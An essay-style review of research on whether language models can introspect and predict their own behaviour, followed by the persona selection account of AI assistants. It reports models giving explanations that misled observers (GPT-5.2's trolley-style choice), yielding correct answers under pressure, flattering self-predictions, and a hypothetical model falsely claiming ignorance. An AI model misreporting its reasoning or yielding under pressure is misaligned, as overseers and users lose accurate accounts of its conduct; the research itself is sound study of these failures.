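Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to answer questions about how they would respond to a given prompt, such as whether the response would be an even number. Even after GPT-4o was trained on Llama 70B's behaviour, Llama predicted that behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation of such results: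 two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but attributes this to the abstractions a model has learned rather than to any awareness of its own processing.

Some apparent successes at introspection need no inside information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested models' reports of their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the reports followed the style of the text instead of the actual setting, and another model that read the same text judged the temperature just as well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined tests in which models predict labels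 derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better.

Two other studies from 2026 do find an advantage. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models, without special training, on tasks such as predicting a particular word of their next answer. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. They measured the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the explanation has removed 30 per cent of the errors. Across 18 models, the share ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also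 scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. That principle was short and fit the choice, but when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

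Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way across many situations. They used twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and nine tests of behaviour such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. The models' predictions about capable AI agents in general correlated better with their own behaviour (0.28), as did other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). On tests where a high rate is harmful, predictions from a description alone were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself than when it was about AI agents in general. Llama wrongly predicted that it would never give way under pressure in any school subject,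 which is as compact as a self-description can be.

These results can all be true, because predicting one response is a different task from knowing how one tends to behave. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict its individual responses, its accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but the correlation for its general self-reports rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesise that a model computes its next response while answering a question about it but never computes its average behaviour, which would explain the difference. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

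### The assistant as a selected persona

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026) suggests why a model's self-description might fit AI assistants in general. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, or personas, by predicting text that people have written. They propose that further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

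Part of their argument is that once a network can simulate characters, reusing one of them is a simpler way to fit later training data than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which adapted one pattern of forelimb bones for several purposes. A system that already has a detailed model of people needs only a short description, such as "a helpful, knowledgeable person", to specify a character. But that description also brings in human traits that no one chose. For example, Claude models have referred to "our ancestors", and one running a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

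The account also predicts that descriptions can change behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* cites a similar result from *The Artificial Self*, where changing the description of an AI's identity affected its harmful choices about as much as changing its stated goal.

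Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The underlying network might have goals of its own and only play the Assistant, or it might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. They report evidence against both. Outside conversations, trained models mostly continue text as untrained ones do, which is hard to explain if the network has strong goals of its own. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a task it preferred and one it did not, it favoured the preferred outcome even though the Assistant was not speaking. They also think that much longer training on tasks unlike anything in human writing could make the account less accurate.

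They describe one way a character that answers accurately could still give a false report. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, "I don't know" would be true of the character but false of the system producing it.
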